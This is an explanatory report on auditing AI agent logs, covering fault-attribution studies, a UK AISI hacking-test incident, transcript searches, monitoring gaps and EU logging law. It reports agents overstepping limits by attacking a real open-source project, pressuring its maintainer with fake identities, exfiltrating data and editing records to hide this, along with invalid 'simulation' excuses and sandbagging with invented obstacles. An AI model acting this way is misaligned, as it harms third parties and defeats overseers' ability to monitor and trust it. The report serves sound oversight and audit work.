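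Hiding the links between steps only slightly reduced the models' ability to find where a fault began, and some models did better without them. The models could still see the steps in order, and these faults had a single origin. Parent IDs are still needed to answer other questions, such as whether the support agent or the checker paid in the refund run.

The names of agents, events and tools helped most in combination with other fields. The models found 86% to 100% of the origins when they had names, decisions, references and the results of the final check, but only 6% to 62% without the names.

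Zhu and Pu also tested each trace with only the fields that map directly onto OpenTelemetry's general conventions. The models still scored at least 99.5% on detecting faults, by a measure that also penalizes false alarms, but they found the right step at most 0.5% of the time. They nearly always chose the step where the damage appeared. A company that also records the model's messages would do better, because those messages would usually contain the decision that caused the fault.

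The benchmark is artificial, so the researchers also tested the five models on 218 real failures from Chen and colleagues. The models named the right step in 10% to 24% of cases when they could see the content, and in none when it was blanked out.

#### Timing

Neither Chen and colleagues nor Zhu and Pu tested traces that lacked only the times or only the model version identifiers. The slow tools in *When Agentic Executions Fail* show that a reader can miss a delay even when the trace records the times.

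Times are most informative when there is a normal run to compare them with, but a single pair of runs can mislead. Seyedghorban and colleagues tested two one-second delays in ChatDev, one to a message between two agents and the other to a model call. The message delay caused the larger mean slowdown (59 seconds against 48), but the model call delay caused the larger median slowdown (13.9 seconds against 6.6). An auditor with only one delayed run of each kind could easily have concluded that either delay slowed the system more.

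### Whether a model admits that the log is insufficient

A model that reads an incomplete trace may still name a cause with confidence. Zhu and Pu tested this with 72 pairs of traces that had different origins but looked exactly the same to the model. They told the models to report insufficient evidence when the trace did not support one origin. In a second version of the prompt, the models also had to rule out the alternatives before answering. The table shows how often each model named a single origin anyway:

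| Model | Basic instruction | Told to rule out alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% |

These traces were detailed but lacked the key evidence. When Zhu and Pu also removed most of the detail, no model named an unsupported origin. A long log that looks thorough can therefore be riskier than a sparse one, because the model has more material for a plausible story.

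With the stricter prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol also refused to answer more of the cases that contained enough evidence (34%, up from 24%). Before relying on a model, an auditor can test it by deleting the decisive field from a solved case and asking it for the cause again. If the model still names a cause, the auditor needs separate evidence for its answers about the real case.

### The UK hacking test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had to reconstruct a serious incident from its own records in July 2026. It had given agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and the developers' filters against hacking turned off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, then created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer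 refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The first warning came from outside the agents' logs, when AISI's security team noticed on July 28 that data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The behavior had begun on July 25, but AISI was not monitoring the test in real time.

Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes of the alert. AISI then reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and expert readers, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the nine Mythos runs and also starts from the transcripts.

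The incident shows why an investigator needs both the agent's log and outside records. After someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. An investigator who visited only the public page afterward might have seen just the edited version. Another agent left messages and accounts on GitHub, which hosts the project, and later agents found and used them. No parent ID would link these agents' runs, because the agents influenced one another through a public website.

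The records showed what the agents did much more clearly than what they understood. In August, AISI could not determine when the agent knew it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed everything was part of the test.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated further by running models in simulated copies of the test. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

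These experiments make the excuse less believable, but they can't show what the model believed in the original run. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. They also warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder; a monitor that accepted "these people are simulated" would have approved the attack.

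### Searching large numbers of transcripts

An organization that finds one incident has to check for others. AISI scanned about 40,000 older transcripts, containing close to four million messages, for similar behavior, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

A search of transcripts can miss an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts from hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The scan found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. In August, while gathering transcripts for an outside reviewer, Anthropic discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts in which Claude had internet access. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January.

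Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude read those and found the same four incidents but no others of similar severity.

The second search is much stronger evidence than the first because it relied far less on guessing which transcripts mattered. Finding the four known cases again is limited evidence that the scan catches most incidents, since a scan with an independent 50% chance of catching each one would still find all four about 6% of the time. Planting a few dozen artificial incidents among the transcripts would give a better estimate of how many the scan misses.

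### When monitors miss the behavior

OpenAI has tested its monitoring on real misbehavior. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed during internal use in ways that OpenAI's earlier tests had not caught. The company paused access and added monitoring of whole runs.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI put the model back into a small set of situations where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model tried without good reason to connect to other employees' machines, but failed. A different auditor might have rated that attempt as more serious.

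Some misbehavior would be hard for any monitor to find in a single run. For example, a coding agent might quietly do worse work for one department, completing 20% of its tasks there and 30% of similar tasks elsewhere.

The agent leaves most tasks unfinished either way, so an incomplete result in one trace would look ordinary. If the agent invented an obstacle to explain the result, a reader who couldn't check the claim might believe it.

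An auditor would need about 390 tasks from each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a gap of that size, according to the formula for comparing two APIs and assuming that the tasks are independent. The log would also have to record each task's department so that the auditor could sort the runs into the two groups.

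## What laws and standards require to be logged

A company that runs an agent can mostly decide whether to log details such as the text of each prompt. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, limits that choice by requiring high-risk AI systems to keep automatic logs. The logging rules do not apply yet, and for most of these systems they don't specify any fields that the log must contain.

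### Which agents the AI Act covers

The Act classifies a system as high-risk because of its use or because of the product it is part of. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives a separate starting date for each:

| High-risk system | Examples | Logging rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | Employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement | December 2, 2027 |
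| AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I | Medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

The date for Annex III was originally August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. According to National Law Review, the change entered into force on July 27. The regulation cites the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for easing the burden on companies. Guides written before that summer may still give the old date.

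The shop's refund agent would probably fall outside these rules, because Annex III doesn't list customer refunds. An agent that decided which of the shop's customers may pay in installments would be assessing credit and would normally count as high-risk. A provider can conclude that a listed system poses no significant risk, but it must document that assessment before selling the system. An auditor who finds no logs should ask for the documented assessment.

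### Articles 12, 19 and 26(6)

Suppose the shop buys its installment agent from a software company. In the Act's terms, the software company is the provider and the shop is the deployer. Three articles set out their logging duties:

| Article | Who must comply | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
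| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Both companies must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. Other EU or national law, especially data protection law, can set a different period. If the agent refused a customer on March 1 and she complained in October, the six months would already have passed. The shop could say it had complied, but a regulator might answer that six months was too short for credit decisions.

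When an agent runs on the provider's servers, the phrase "under its control" determines which logs each company must keep. If the shop can download only names and times, it has to keep that export and the provider has to keep the rest, so an auditor should ask both companies. Under Article 21, a regulator can obtain the provider's logs with a reasoned request. The Act gives customers no similar right, although data protection law lets them ask for the personal data in a log.

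Article 12 requires systems to "technically allow" automatic recording, and Articles 19 and 26(6) concern logs a system has already generated. Read literally, none of the three forbids a deployer from turning content recording off. A deployer would be unwise to rely on that reading, because it must also monitor the system in use and may need the logs to do so.

### What Article 12 leaves open

For most high-risk systems, Article 12 requires only that the log can record events relevant to three purposes:

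- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- the provider's monitoring of the system after its release
- the deployer's monitoring of its operation

The article doesn't mention tool arguments, prompts, retrieved documents or model versions. Providers have to decide which of these to log based on the stated purposes of logging, and they may reasonably disagree. *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide, interprets the first purpose to include tracking the data used to train a model. A narrower interpretation would cover only the running system.

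There is a fairly good argument that the first purpose calls for logging the model version. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan in its initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. If the provider assessed the installment agent with one model and an alias later pointed to another, a log without model versions couldn't show when the change happened. But a provider that had planned for such updates could argue that they weren't substantial modifications.

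Article 12 lists required contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification. An example is a camera system that compares passing faces with a watchlist. Its log must include at least:

- the start and end of each use
- the reference database
- the input that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

This list is more useful for investigating false matches than missed ones, because it requires a record of the input only when the system finds a match. The log must therefore contain the input if the system wrongly matches a passerby to a wanted person, but it need not if the system fails to recognize someone on the watchlist.

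*Record-Keeping*, an unfinished compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP, lists nearly the same four items as minimum requirements for high-risk systems in general. The Act applies them only to biometric systems, so a provider that followed the guide could log the wrong things for a credit-assessment agent.

A detailed technical log may also omit what the people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that when people and AI work together on high-risk tasks, logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions is not enough to comply with Article 12. It attributes many serious failures to problems such as unclear roles, poor delegation and weak oversight. The $480 refund had a problem of this kind, and a log of its tool calls wouldn't show whose job it was to ask a manager. Whether Article 12 legally requires a record of what the people did is still a matter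 of interpretation.

### The standards meant to fill the gap

The EU leaves much of this detail to technical standards. Companies don't have to follow them, but once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, a company that complies with it is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286, the first standard for the Act, in 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard covers quality management rather than logging. The EU cited the standard in October, according to Digital Policy Alert.

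Two standards on logging are further behind. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical foundation, and the European one, prEN 18229-1, connects it to the Act.

| Document | Stage | Planned European publication |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft, reached by June 2026 | June 14, 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Open to formal comment from May 28, 2026 | May 30, 2027 |

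*Artificial intelligence*, an entry from DIN, Germany's standards body, still lists the international document as a project. If both documents keep to this schedule, providers of Annex III systems will have about six months to apply them before the logging duties begin.

#### The international draft

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), an earlier draft of the international standard, makes risk the basis for choosing which events to log. According to its introduction, developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running. The draft also requires logs to let a reader link related events, if this is feasible and necessary to manage risk. In an agent trace, parent IDs and tool call IDs could provide these links.

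VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), from a German engineering association, summarizes the information that the draft requires:

- details of each error, such as its code, message and severity
- how the system handled the error, including retries, fallbacks and recovery steps
- context such as timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs

This would help an auditor investigate a refund that timed out, but the refund on order 4417 produced no error. The switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 might count as a fallback. But the API returned a successful reply, so the harness might not have treated the switch as error handling.

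The draft's documentation requirements may help an auditor more than its list of log contents. Where applicable, the provider has to justify how it chose the events to log and how accurate the timestamps are. It also has to specify how the system handles failures, such as full log memory. For a payment agent, the auditor should be able to learn from this documentation whether the agent keeps making payments when it can't log.

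#### The European draft

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *prEN 18229-1* (2026) defines traceability more fully than Article 12 does. Under the draft, a regulator or provider must be able to verify from the logs that the system operated "in conformity with the version placed on the market" and within its intended purpose. Verifying this for an agent would be difficult unless the logs recorded the versions of its model, instructions and tools.

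The draft also defines an event to include an expected change that doesn't happen. An ordinary trace contains only the steps that ran, so a missing approval leaves no span. Under the draft's definition, a harness could log an event when an expected manager's approval doesn't arrive. This wouldn't have caught the refund on order 4417, because the agent was following version 3 of the policy, under which no approval was expected.

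If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the draft requires the provider to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it to its source. That could take far longer than six months. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that the draft also includes a table of events to log and a clause on continually reassessing which events to include.

Some companies already offer products for complying with these articles. Naik and colleagues say that their tracing platform, Traccia, creates evidence packages mapped to Articles 12, 19 and 26(6), among others. Until the logging standards are finished, such a mapping reflects the company's own interpretation of the law.

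### Financial records

Some older laws are much more specific because they regulate an activity, whatever software carries it out. The EU's financial market rules, MiFID II and MiFIR, require investment firms to keep data on their orders and transactions for five years. The record of a decision to trade includes the client, financial instrument, price, quantity and time, and identifies the person or algorithm responsible.

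If a firm's agent decided by itself to buy 500 shares for a client, the firm would need an algorithm ID for the agent. An auditor could expect the firm's records to show which system bought the shares, for whom, when and at what price. The rules don't require the firm to record the prompt or the research the agent read, so the records might not show why it bought the shares. The rules also predate LLM agents and don't specify whether a new model behind the same alias needs a new ID.

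These rules do require firms to keep the text of electronic communications related to clients' orders for five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks. This would very likely include a chat in which a client tells an agent to sell shares.

Under the AI Act, financial institutions keep the logs of their high-risk AI systems as part of the documentation that financial law already requires.

Governments have also begun to publish guidance specifically for agents. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, released in January 2026, covers the monitoring of agents after deployment, but it is voluntary.

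### Data protection

Agent logs usually contain personal data, so in the EU they also have to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Three of its rules conflict with keeping everything:

| GDPR rule | What it means for a trace |
|---|---|
| Data minimization | Log only the personal data needed for a stated purpose |
| Storage limitation | Delete or anonymize the data when that purpose no longer requires it |
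| Right to erasure | Delete a person's data on request, unless an exception applies |

The right to erasure has exceptions for data that a company needs to meet a legal obligation or to handle legal claims. Suppose the installment agent refuses a customer in March, and in May she asks the shop to delete her data. The shop could keep the logs that Article 26(6) of the AI Act covers. After the retention period, it would need another reason to keep them, such as a pending lawsuit.

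It is less clear how much text this exception protects. An investment firm can cite a rule that requires it to record the price of each trade, but no line in the AI Act requires the shop to record the customer's full messages, so the shop has to argue that one of Article 12's purposes requires them. The international draft would help because the provider would have to justify its choice of events and any limits it set for privacy.

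The AI Act probably does not require logging for the refund agent, so the shop would need another reason to keep the agent's prompts, such as possible disputes over refunds.

In 2021, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, recommended that organizations generally keep logs for six months to a year and justify longer periods. The AI Act's six-month minimum fits within that range. But the CNIL's advice mainly concerned records of who viewed or changed data, and a full prompt can reveal much more about a customer than such records.

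A company can reduce the conflict between logging and privacy by replacing names with codes and storing the key separately. Engineers can then work with the traces without seeing names, though the GDPR still treats the coded data as personal while someone can link it back to a person. An auditor investigating one refund could ask for only the identities involved.

The same method works for employees, whose data the GDPR also protects. If each employee had a separate code, an auditor could still find out whether a manager or a trainee had approved a refund.

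### The five audit questions

The table compares the five audit questions with the logging requirements in the AI Act, the EU's financial rules and the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970. The biometric entries apply only to remote biometric identification.

| Audit question | What the law expressly requires | What the draft adds | What neither specifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the system do, and which part of it acted? | The person or algorithm behind an investment decision | Component identifiers, and links between related events where risk requires them | A record of every step and its parent |
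| With which inputs did each action run? | The terms of an investment order; the input behind a biometric match | Inputs and outputs relevant to detecting events | Tool arguments, both as the model wrote them and as the harness ran them |
| What information did the model have? | The reference database for a biometric search | Use of stored or external data, as something a log can include | The full prompt and the version of each retrieved document |
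| Which model produced each reply? | Nothing specific | Fallbacks after errors | The model version identifier for each reply |
| Which checks came before the action, and what did they find? | The people who verified a biometric result | Interventions by users or operators | What the checker saw and which criterion it applied |
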